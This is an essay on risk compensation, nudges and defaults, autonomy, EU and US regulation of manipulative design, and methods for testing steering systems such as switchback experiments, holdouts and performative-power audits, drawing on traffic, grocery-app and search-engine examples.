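The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled the expected reduction in deaths. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how often riskier behaviour completely offsets the benefit of a safety measure. With red-light cameras, much of the disagreement is about statistics. Earlier studies typically estimated that cameras reduced collisions by 10 to 20 per cent, and a study of Houston by Ko and colleagues found a reduction of 37 per cent.

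In an appendix to their Houston paper, Gallagher and Fisher (2019) argue that such studies count a return to normal as an effect of the cameras. Cities often install cameras where crashes have recently been unusually frequent, and the number would probably fall anyway. The standard method, called empirical Bayes, is meant to correct for this by averaging a junction's own record with a prediction based on other junctions.

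Suppose a junction usually has 10 crashes a year, as the prediction also says, but had 16 last year by chance. Ko and colleagues gave the prediction a weight of between 3 and 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the method expects this many crashes next year without a camera:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 16 = 15.7

If the number returns to 10, the camera gets credit for a 36 per cent reduction that would have happened anyway.

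Defenders of the method say it does correct for chance. They can argue that it deliberately gives the prediction a low weight, because a busy junction's own record contains more information than a prediction based on a few features such as traffic volume. Using several years of records would also make the error smaller than in this example. But when Gallagher and Fisher applied the method to invented crash data with imaginary cameras, it consistently showed a nonexistent effect. On Houston's real data it showed a 30 per cent reduction, or 5 per cent for a more restricted set of observations, while the comparison based on the vote showed no significant reduction.

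This criticism also affects the evidence on adaptive signals, because Tang and colleagues used empirical Bayes and Avelar and colleagues used it among other methods. The problem would be smaller if cities chose those roads because of congestion rather than a recent run of crashes.

Safety measures differ in their effects, so even a perfect statistical method would not give one answer for all of them. The timers in Toronto increased total collisions but reduced pedestrian injuries, the cameras in Houston seem to have produced no overall gain, and the adaptive signals in Virginia coincided with fewer crashes. Measures that backfire probably also attract more attention than measures that work. An operator should therefore not assume that people will cancel every safety gain. People are most likely to offset a measure when they notice the change and can benefit from reacting to it, which is why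 the procedure starts with a list of the possible benefits.

### Hiding the cue, removing the reward or limiting the program

Kapoor and Magesan suggest replacing Toronto's visible timers with a spoken countdown that only pedestrians can hear. Pedestrians would still know how long they had to cross, but drivers couldn't use the countdown to try to beat the light. However, deaf pedestrians would lose the countdown, and drivers might still get the information elsewhere, such as from an app that predicts when lights will change. The proposal also raises the question of whether hiding information from drivers respects them. Alternatively, the city could keep visible timers only at its most dangerous junctions, where they may have reduced collisions.

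If a cue does harm by distracting people, removing it is enough to stop the harm. In Texas, the extra crashes stopped after the campaign weeks, so the state could prevent them by no longer showing the count.

When people are after a reward, removing the reward is more reliable than hiding the cue, because they have less reason to look for another way to get it. The apps in Suzhou do this by adding back time spent at red lights. Gallagher similarly suggests redesigning junctions, for example as roundabouts, where drivers have no green light to catch. Rebuilding a junction costs far more than changing an app, though. The right approach for riders also depends on what else they gain by hurrying.

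An operator can also put hard limits on what its program may do. For a signal, the program would then maximise its objective only over plans in which

- every green lasts at least a set minimum
- nobody waits longer than a set maximum
- every yellow lasts long enough for drivers at the expected speed to stop or get through.

In the earlier example, lengthening the yellow from 3 seconds to 3.5 removes the dilemma zone, because the car now covers 52.5 metres during the yellow, exactly its stopping distance. But a car travelling at 18 metres a second covers only 63 metres and needs 72 to stop, so the zone returns for drivers who speed. Some drivers may also learn to treat a longer yellow as extra green, which is another reason to measure again later.

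Hard limits are safer than penalties in the objective, because a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a program that times traffic lights scores each plan by the minutes of delay saved, minus 3 for each additional driver expected to run a red. Cutting a side road's green from 12 seconds to 6 saves 20 minutes of delay an hour in light traffic and 50 in heavy traffic, and ten more drivers run the red either way. The penalty is 30, so the program keeps the longer green in light traffic but cuts it in heavy traffic, when there are more cars to hit. A minimum green of 12 seconds would prevent the cut however much delay it saved.

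The signal's controller should enforce these limits separately and reject any plan that breaks them, so that safety does not depend on what the program has learned. Each limit adds some delay, covers only the risk the designer had in mind, and leaves people's incentives unchanged. Drivers can still speed up to beat the countdown when the signal's timings are within every limit, so the operator has to deal with the countdown as well.

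## Leaving people free to choose otherwise

A city can make a road safer by hiding a countdown from drivers so that they don't race it. Some people would say this fails to respect drivers' autonomy, while others would say drivers lose no freedom worth having. The two sides may agree on all the facts and differ only in what they mean by autonomy.

### Four things that respecting autonomy can mean

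An operator who promises to respect people's autonomy might be promising any of these:

- to keep their options open and cheap to take
- not to bypass their judgement
- not to shape their wants behind their backs
- not to leave them subject to a power they can't contest.

John Stuart Mill's private sphere, which neither the state nor society may enter, is mainly about keeping people's options open. Kant tied self-government to reason, so a default that works because nobody notices it violates his idea even if one tap would undo it. For Ronald Dworkin, an autonomous person's choices add up to a life that reflects their own character and values. A feed that gives someone new tastes can undermine this even when each click looks reasonable. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, traces these ideas, doubts that anyone was ever free of outside influence, and argues that autonomy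 comes in degrees and depends on a person's surroundings. An operator therefore can't respect autonomy by having no influence, and has to ask which kinds of influence leave people able to run their own lives.

The worry about power is more political. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* describes a future in which people live under algorithmic governance that they neither create nor control. That would be troubling even if everyone were treated well.

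These promises can conflict even over a default setting. Suppose a grocery app presets shared delivery, in which one van serves a whole street, and customers can switch to a separate delivery with one tap at no extra cost. Customers keep both options, but many will never notice the setting, so the app has bypassed their judgement. The app could instead make everyone choose before paying. That would involve their judgement but remove the option of ordering without thinking about delivery. Or it could let customers vote on how deliveries work, which would give them power over the app. But the winners might abolish separate deliveries, leaving the losers with fewer options than they had under the default.

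Fremont's traffic policies show a similar conflict. Its turn bans removed options, but drivers could read the signs and challenge a ticket in court. Its slower signals didn't close any routes, but drivers had no ticket to challenge, and those who hadn't heard of the policy would probably blame the wait on traffic. Someone who cares most about open options should prefer the slower signals, while someone who cares most about judgement, or about being able to contest a decision, should prefer the bans.

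### Steering people for their own good

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to leave them best off, arrange it at random or try to make them as obese as possible. She could also try to give them what they would have chosen by themselves, but such a choice may not exist, because people often have no settled preference until they see the options arranged.

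A study of what people would pay for safer roads supports this point. The researchers showed some people a starting figure of £25 and others £75, then moved it up and down to find the least and the most each would pay. To cut the yearly risk of death by 4 in 100,000, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started at £75 would pay at least £232. An operator couldn't simply give these people what they wanted, because what they would pay depended on the starting figure.

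Sunstein and Thaler argue that since any arrangement will influence customers, the director should pick one that is good for them and let them easily avoid it. Being able to avoid it easily also protects customers from a director who is mistaken or has bad motives.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that every choice comes in some form, but nobody has to design that form to influence people, just as nobody planned the layout of many old cities. An employer with a pension plan can enrol everyone, enrol no one or make each employee decide, and a neutrally worded question need not push them either way. Koralus concedes that asking such a question about everything would exhaust people's attention, so some defaults have to remain. The argument from inevitability therefore shows that operators must set some defaults, but not that they may look for more choices to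 influence.

People may also have good reasons for not wanting to decide. An employee might think the employer knows more about pensions, or might have better things to do. Sunstein and Thaler point out that forcing such a person to choose is paternalistic too. Koralus worries about AI systems making more and more of people's decisions, and calls the result "autocomplete for life". If one system steers everybody the same way, fewer people try alternatives, and society learns less from their experience.

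Whether steering leaves people free depends largely on whether they knowingly declined to decide or never noticed there was a decision. In Save More Tomorrow, which Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent of their pay to 11.6 per cent in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Inertia probably kept many of them in, but they had chosen to join. An app could similarly offer a "choose for me" button, as long as it explained what it would try to achieve and let people take the decision back.

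### Nudges that update themselves

A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps also influences drivers, but when a driver ignores a suggested turn, it plans a new route from the car's current position. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) uses this contrast to introduce nudges that software keeps adjusting for each person as data arrive about that person and everyone else.

Yeung accepts that such nudges are more precise than a speed hump, but objects to the power and motive behind them. A hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change to Facebook's ranking can affect millions of people, and Facebook makes it for commercial reasons. The average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined what they saw. They were free to look for the rest but couldn't know what they were missing.

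People may still ignore the system's suggestions, but this protects them less when the system uses each refusal to decide what to try next. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) distinguishes a potent design, which gets most people to take the option its architect favours, from one that leaves people better off in their own judgement. Software can measure potency from clicks, but it can't as easily measure whether people are better off. If it optimises for potency, it will learn to overcome refusals, including those of people who had good reason to refuse.

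### Whether telling people is enough

Yeung doubts that disclosure can solve the problem. According to one estimate, reading every privacy policy a person meets online would take 244 hours a year. A notice short enough to read leaves out what people need to know, and a complete description of a constantly changing system would overwhelm them. Yeung also imagines a sign at the cafeteria's entrance explaining that the healthier food is displayed more prominently to make customers more likely to choose it. The sign would be honest, but Yeung expects it to weaken the nudge, and the philosopher Luc Bovens likewise wrote that such techniques "work best in the dark".

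The evidence is mostly against them on this last point. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, concludes that people respond equally to a nudge whether or not they know about it and its purpose. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about a pre-filled grocery cart made them considerably more willing to accept it. There is less evidence from field studies. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* mentions only one earlier field study of disclosure in promoting healthy eating.

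An operator therefore seems to lose little by disclosing a default. But a default may work as well after disclosure because people approve of it or because they never took in the notice, so this finding doesn't answer Yeung's objection that people don't read notices.

Disclosure also can't make every purpose acceptable. Yeung imagines a social network whose terms state that its feed favours its preferred political candidates. Users who read this and stay have arguably consented, but everyone else affected by the election result has not.

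Hiding a countdown from drivers is easier to defend, because it deceives nobody. With the spoken countdown that Kapoor and Magesan proposed for Toronto, drivers would still see the yellow light and could do everything the law allows. The policy would also protect other people as well as the drivers. The main objection is that the city would withhold true information from all drivers because some misuse it. The objection has some force, since a careful driver could use a timer to brake more gently.

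One test of such a policy is whether it would still work if people knew about it. This one would, because drivers who know about the spoken countdown still can't use it to race the light. Hiding the countdown therefore seems acceptable if the city publicly explains the change, gives deaf pedestrians an alternative and lets people argue for bringing the visible timers back.

### How strong defaults are

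In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) found that defaults had an average effect of *d* = 0.68 across 58 studies with 73,675 participants, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If half of people would pick an option without a default, an effect of this size means that roughly three-quarters end up with it when it is the default. Most of the studies found the expected effect, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as what they already had.

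*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) stresses that default effects vary and reports that they fade when people take longer to decide. Giving people time may therefore restore some of the judgement that a default bypasses.

These averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The main dispute is about nudges in general, for which Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for missing studies and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got roughly zero. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues' estimate fell from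 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. They call the evidence for this group inconclusive.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both corrections assume true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91 per cent of the published results are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. If nudges seldom backfire, those results never existed and the corrections are too large. Replication Index's own method, which uses only positive results, gives an average effect of 0.37.

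That figure also needs to be interpreted carefully, because it averages only the successes. If true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. An operator therefore can't use the figure to predict whether its own default will succeed.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original average and the corrected one are meaningless because they mix such different interventions. One of the pooled results, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served larger portions. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

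Larger reviews have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a review of 1,638 studies that found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to almost zero after a correction for small studies. According to the review, such corrections can go too far. The group that includes defaults had the highest average, 0.40, but it was not reliably higher than the others. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) also points to trials by two large US government nudge units, whose complete records include the failures. Their nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for nudges in academic journals. Defaults are probably stronger than most nudges, but the range is so wide that an operator has to measure the effect of its own defaults.

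Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, even though people might welcome them as a smaller threat to freedom, because the benefits shrink while many of the moral objections stay the same. For example, a government that secretly steers people escapes democratic control whether it changes the behaviour of 1 per cent of them or 20 per cent.

There is less research on defaults built into apps. For *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2024), Schaffner and colleagues recruited 76 Netflix users in the United States. Turning autoplay off significantly reduced how long they watched each day and in each session. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its effects on them. The study is small, and shorter sessions don't prove that people had wanted to stop sooner, but the result shows that an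 interface default can change a daily habit.

### Turning the four meanings into tests

An operator can check each promise separately. The last column gives a way in which a poor system could still pass.

| Promise | Test | How a poor system could pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep options open** | Count the steps needed to leave, and compare them with the steps needed to stay or join | Leaving is easy, but the old setting soon returns |
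| **Don't bypass judgement** | Tell people about the steering, offer an equal choice and see who keeps what they have | People ignore the message |
| **Don't covertly shape wants** | Compare people who have lived with different settings | Everyone compared has had much the same influence |
| **Let people contest** | Record how many appeals change a decision or the rule behind it | Appeals fix single cases and leave a bad rule in place |

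A few extra steps may keep people from switching as effectively as a default does. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.67 for making an option less convenient and 0.58 for defaults, though both figures are imprecise and the first comes from only five results. Sunstein and Thaler treat how hard it is to opt out as a matter of degree. They would allow an employer to require a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before an employee leaves a pension plan. Such a delay might help people think about a pension, but it would be hard to justify for turning off autoplay.

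As with feeds, people's approval of a setting can't show whether the setting has changed what they want. An operator that suspects such a change needs a comparison group, and possibly a limit on how much the AI may shift people's preferences.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes between appeals that reject a decision, modify it for the present case or change the rules for future cases. Herrmann thinks that people should need to intervene only occasionally, and that a system that routinely needs intervention should be replaced or reconfigured. Many successful appeals can therefore be a sign of bad design, as when a customer has to reject shared delivery every week.

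### A default under test

Suppose the grocery app assigns new customers at random to different versions of its checkout. When customers must choose, 40 per cent pick shared delivery, but 75 per cent end up with it when it is the default.

Of every 100 customers who get the default, 75 end up with shared delivery, and at least 35 of those would have picked separate delivery if the app had made them choose. The number could be as high as 60 if the default also led 25 people who would otherwise have picked shared delivery to reject it, perhaps because they dislike being steered.

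The app now tells those 75 customers that it preset shared delivery to save fuel, and asks which they want from now on, with two equal buttons. Suppose 24 keep shared delivery, 21 switch and 30 don't answer. Of the 45 who answered, 53 per cent kept shared delivery. Counting the other 30 as agreeing would raise the figure to 72 per cent of all 75, but it would repeat the problem with the default, which relied on people doing nothing. To find out what those 30 want, the operator could have the app ask again at their next checkout and require an answer.

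Suppose everyone then answers and 35 switch. That leaves 40 on the default, the same number as when customers had to choose. The 35 had stayed on the default even though they preferred something else, so the operator should drop the default or ask customers to choose.

If only 5 switch, 70 remain, which is 30 more than would have picked shared delivery at the start. Those 30 people may have had no strong preference, or they may have tried it and liked it. They may also be defending a choice they never made. Cavalli describes experiments in which people picked the most attractive of several faces and were then given a different one. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen it.

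A second group, with separate delivery as the default, would help to distinguish between these explanations. The app would tell both groups about their default and ask everyone the same question. If 45 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of the other then wanted shared delivery, telling and asking people would have removed most of the default's effect. If the figures were 70 and 30, the default would still determine the outcome for many customers, and the fact that people seem content with it would not be enough to justify keeping either one.

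In the meantime, the app shouldn't treat the original 75 per cent as evidence of what customers like, or an effect of the default will look like a reason to keep it.

### The law on manipulative and addictive design

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

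The grocery default would be legal under Article 5, since a later delivery is not normally a significant harm. Harm can also build up over time, so the ban might cover a feed that gradually damages its users' health, but it would be hard to prove that the feed caused the damage.

The Digital Services Act requires less. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions practices such as repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice and making a service harder to leave than to join. However, the article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and small firms are generally exempt. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.

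In October 2025, an Amsterdam court applied these rules in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Users of Facebook and Instagram could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps kept returning them to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to keep the feed users chose. Counting only the steps needed to switch would not have revealed this problem.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It pointed to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond to it.

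The Act gives people a right to complain when a platform removes or restricts a post for breaking its rules, but no comparable right to contest how the platform ranks everything else. It therefore does more to keep people's options open than to let them challenge a system that steers them.

Another EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, could deal with manipulative and addictive design more directly. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

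The United States relies more on general consumer law and on lawsuits. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and making them go through four pages and six clicks to cancel. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to examine features such as autoplay, though it doesn't set a rule for other apps.

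### Where nobody can leave

A driver can't opt out of a traffic light, and the light would be useless if every driver could. People can sometimes take another road, but the same program may control the signals there too. Sunstein and Thaler's main safeguard, an easy way to opt out, is therefore missing. Individual consent can't replace it, because giving one driver a green light means giving another a red one.

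Collective consent could partly solve this problem. Few residents would want to vote on the length of each green light, but an elected council could decide what the program should optimise, for example by setting how much a minute of a pedestrian's time counts compared with a minute of a driver's. Engineers would then choose the timings, and residents could challenge either the timings at a particular junction or the objective. This would provide much of the procedure that Trivedi and colleagues demand.

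A majority can still treat a minority badly. Suppose a new signal plan saves 900 drivers ten seconds each and makes 30 pedestrians wait another minute. It saves drivers 150 minutes in total and delays pedestrians by 30, and a vote among everyone affected would probably approve it. If the pedestrians are mostly residents of a care home, the council might want a maximum wait that an ordinary vote on signal timings can't remove.

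The voters must also include the right people. A regional transport authority would represent more of Fremont's commuters than the city council does, though it might give less weight to the residents whose streets had filled with cars. The city could keep control of its local streets and let the regional authority review any signal timing meant to push traffic elsewhere.

None of this lets each driver consent individually, and those who lose the vote still have to wait at the red light. But they can find out who decided, argue for a change and vote again. The council could also approve a plan for only two years, so that the previous timings return unless it votes to renew.

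## Testing a change and deciding whether to keep it

Online companies usually test a change with an *A/B test*. They assign people at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B), wait a week or two and compare the groups. The result is reliable if people respond straight away and if one person's version doesn't affect anybody else. Steering systems often violate both conditions.

### A gain that vanishes at full rollout

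A hypothetical city has 100 ride-hailing drivers and 100 ride requests an hour. The company tests a new way of positioning idle drivers by sending half of them closer to where it expects the next requests. Those drivers take 60 rides an hour and the others take 40, so the test shows a gain of 50 per cent. But passengers still request only 100 rides an hour. The better-placed drivers take ten rides that the others would have had, and once every driver is positioned the new way, each is back to an average of one ride an hour.

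A smaller test would be just as misleading. If a driver with the new positioning is always 1.5 times as likely to get a ride as one without it, the test will show a 50% advantage on average, however few drivers have the new positioning.

| Drivers with new positioning | Rides for each of them | Rides for each of the others | Gain shown by the test | Total rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.43 | 0.95 | 50% | 100 |
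| **50** | 1.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 100 |
| **90** | 1.03 | 0.69 | 50% | 100 |
| **100** | 1.00 | – | None to compare | 100 |

The third column shows that the drivers whose positioning stayed the same are getting fewer rides than before the test. An operator that only compares the two groups with each other will miss this problem.

Interference can also hide a real effect. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) gives the example of a platform that changes what viewers see to affect creators. If the platform randomises viewers one by one, every creator gets feedback from a mix of viewers with the old version and viewers with the new one. A comparison between creators will then show no effect, however large the true effect is and however many viewers are added.

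### Randomising places or hours

The company could instead give the new positioning to every driver in some cities and to none in others. Rides that one driver takes from another in the same city then cancel out, and the test measures whether total rides increase. But the sample is much smaller, since a company with a million drivers may operate in only 50 cities. Cities also differ in weather, events and competition. Using districts instead of cities gives more units, but drivers cross between districts, so some of the rides gained in one district may have been taken from another.

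A *switchback* experiment gives the whole city the same setting at any one time, and switches between the old and new settings from one block of time to the next. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) reports that DoorDash, Lyft and Airbnb use this design, although it is still hard to work out in advance how likely a test is to detect a real effect.

The main difficulty is choosing the length of the blocks. *Designing Time Series Experiments in A/B Testing with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ride-hailing policies move drivers around a city gradually, so a policy's effects carry over into later periods. Suppose drivers take half an hour to move into new positions, which then add ten rides an hour. If the company alternates between the old and new settings every hour, each hour begins with drivers where the previous setting put them. Both kinds of hour then get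 five extra rides, and the test shows no difference. Choosing each hour's setting by coin toss would show half the true effect on average. Discarding the first half-hour of every block would recover the full effect but throw away half the data.

Longer blocks are less affected by carryover, but there are fewer of them to compare. In the ride-hailing simulation in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), 300,000 requests make 300 blocks of 1,000 requests each, but only 30 blocks of 10,000. Switchbacks can therefore measure responses that fade within hours, such as where drivers wait, but not habits that take weeks to form.

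A staggered rollout allows more time to measure effects. Every area eventually gets the change, in an order unrelated to its expected results, and the areas still waiting serve as the comparison. Toronto installed its countdown timers in roughly this way. The comparison group shrinks until it disappears at the end of the rollout, so an operator who wants to measure effects after a year has to leave some areas waiting that long.

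### When a short test is good enough

People who run these tests for a living worry less about slow adaptation than one might expect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect often changes in size over time but rarely switches between good and bad. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

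However, the exceptions they list include pricing and the quality of ranked content, which steering systems typically adjust. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking that demoted clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. In both cases, a short test would have favoured the version that people ended up using less.

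Even at an error rate of 5 per cent, a company that runs 10,000 tests a year would make 500 wrong decisions. The true rate is also uncertain. Sigerson and colleagues point out that systematic evidence is scarce, and that teams usually end tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for months are not typical. Most of the evidence concerns business measures such as daily use. A short test can predict these correctly without showing whether people are glad of the change.

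An effect can also keep its direction but grow enough over time to change the decision. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, with the highest group hearing more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Ads reduced listening three times as much as a one-month test would have shown.

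In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect of ads on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. How long a test should run therefore depends on the outcome it measures as well as the change it tests.

Non-experimental data is a poor substitute for waiting for a long experiment to finish. When the researchers behind the 21-month experiment applied standard statistical methods to Pandora's non-experimental data, the results suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

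### Keeping some people on the old setting

A *holdout* is a small random group that an operator keeps on the old setting, sometimes for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses one that Facebook has maintained since 2013, in which 0.5 per cent of users see no ads. A 2022 survey of 53,166 users in 13 countries used choices with real consequences to measure how much money people would need to give up Facebook for a month. People without ads needed $31.95 and people with ads needed $31.04, a difference small enough to be chance. But people with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, so whether nine years of ads did any harm depends on which measure one trusts.

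Holdouts have several drawbacks. Engineers have to keep the old version working, and either the people in the holdout or everyone else will be using the worse version. Facebook's holdout members did not know they were in one, which is easier to defend when the holdout spares them ads than it would be if it kept them on a more dangerous setting. A holdout also doesn't remove interference, because its members still have friends who see ads and may post less as a result. Sigerson and colleagues note that because the rest of the service keeps changing, a long holdout often measures a series of changes, and it can be hard to tell which of them mattered.

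### Switching people back to see what they have learned

Google's search ad experiments, run before 2015, are the classic example of measuring adaptation directly. The researchers tested whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which they called *ads blindness*. A normal A/B test can't easily separate this learning from the immediate effect of the ads on the page.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a simple solution, which is to show both groups the same ads after months of different ones. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must come from what they experienced earlier. If one group now clicks on nine ads per thousand searches and the other on ten, the first has learned to click 10 per cent less.

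This method produces no result until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a third group. Its members see the new ads on one randomly chosen day and the old ads on nearly all other days. On any given day, the researchers can compare people who are used to the new ads with people who are not, while both see the new ads. Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off.

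*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this learning to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked on. Google changed how it ranked ads and, over two years, cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. The researchers, who worked for Google, say this was good for both users and the business. They measured learning by clicks on ads, though, so their results show that people came to find ads less worth clicking, not how people felt about the service.

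Newer methods are designed to detect learning in an ordinary test. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) tracks how the difference between the two groups changes as people gain experience. Microsoft tested a page that announced an application's new features after an update, with about 300,000 users in each group. Users' behaviour changed over the first week, but by the end of the third week the page no longer had a significant effect.

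In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) use the fact that people enter a test on different days to compare, on any date, users who have had the change for some time with users who have just received it. They also count the people who leave. If 100 users each click on one ad a day and a change drives ten of them away, the average among active users is still one click a day, but total clicks fall by 10 per cent.

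The test of this method used records from 41,768 users, with artificial effects added. In one scenario, extra ads raised clicks in the first week and had almost no lasting effect on the users who stayed, but so many users left that the change lost value overall. The method has to extrapolate from two weeks of data, assuming that learning follows a particular curve. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to settle. When users adjust that slowly, the extrapolation can justify running a longer test but can't replace it.

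### Measuring how far an operator can steer

All of these designs ask what one particular change does. An outsider may want to know how much the operator could do if it chose to, which is its performative power. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people and F is the set of changes the operator could make. For each person u, z(u) is their present behaviour and z_f(u) is what they would do under change f. dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone. Performative power is the largest average shift that any available change could cause.

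If three possible rankings would change people's daily viewing by an average of 10, 25 and 40 minutes, the operator's power over viewing time is 40 minutes, the largest of the three. An auditor who can test only the second ranking still learns that the power is at least 25 minutes. The measure is practical because testing any single change gives a minimum in this way.

An ordinary test that compares averages can underestimate an operator's power, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average but both count towards that power. If a ranking makes half of its users watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, average viewing stays the same even though every user's viewing has changed by an hour. Apart from sampling error, such a test can't overestimate the operator's power.

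Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator with little power gains little from steering, so low power is reassuring. But high power doesn't prove harm, because a search engine that everyone rightly trusts would also have a lot of it.

### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines without their cooperation. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each new search. They recruited 85 people to use it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers discarded each person's first four days and any clicks they couldn't reliably use. Almost 99 per cent were on Google.

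In Google's own order, the top result got 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. Moving it to third place cut its clicks by more than half. On the roughly 3 per cent of searches where Google displayed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, combined with the box and ads, cut its clicks by 66 per cent.

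In every arrangement tested, the first result got the most clicks, so each arrangement was close to performatively stable. The order still mattered to users, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position.

The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. Each demotion also lasted only one search. If a search engine ranked results badly for months, people might learn to look further down the page or switch to a competitor, so its long-run power could be smaller than these figures suggest.

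### How an outside auditor can use the measure

The researchers apply their results to a real dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. To estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect, an auditor needs three figures:

- the share of the rival's visitors who arrive from Google, say 80 per cent
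- the share of those who arrive while the rival is among the top two results, say 70 per cent
- the share of clicks that a change of layout can take away, which the researchers put at 66 per cent for the first result and assume to be a fifth smaller for the second.

Using the smaller effect for both positions gives

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

Google could then redirect about 30 per cent of the rival's traffic. The auditor doesn't need to see Google's algorithm or define the market it competes in, and could repeat the measurement later to check whether a legal remedy had worked. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, since it relies on assumed shares and a small group of searches. An authority could replace each number with a better one.

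Experiments run by outsiders have to be mild enough for people to tolerate. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the altered results were noticeably worse for users. Outsiders therefore often can't test the changes that would reveal an operator's full power.

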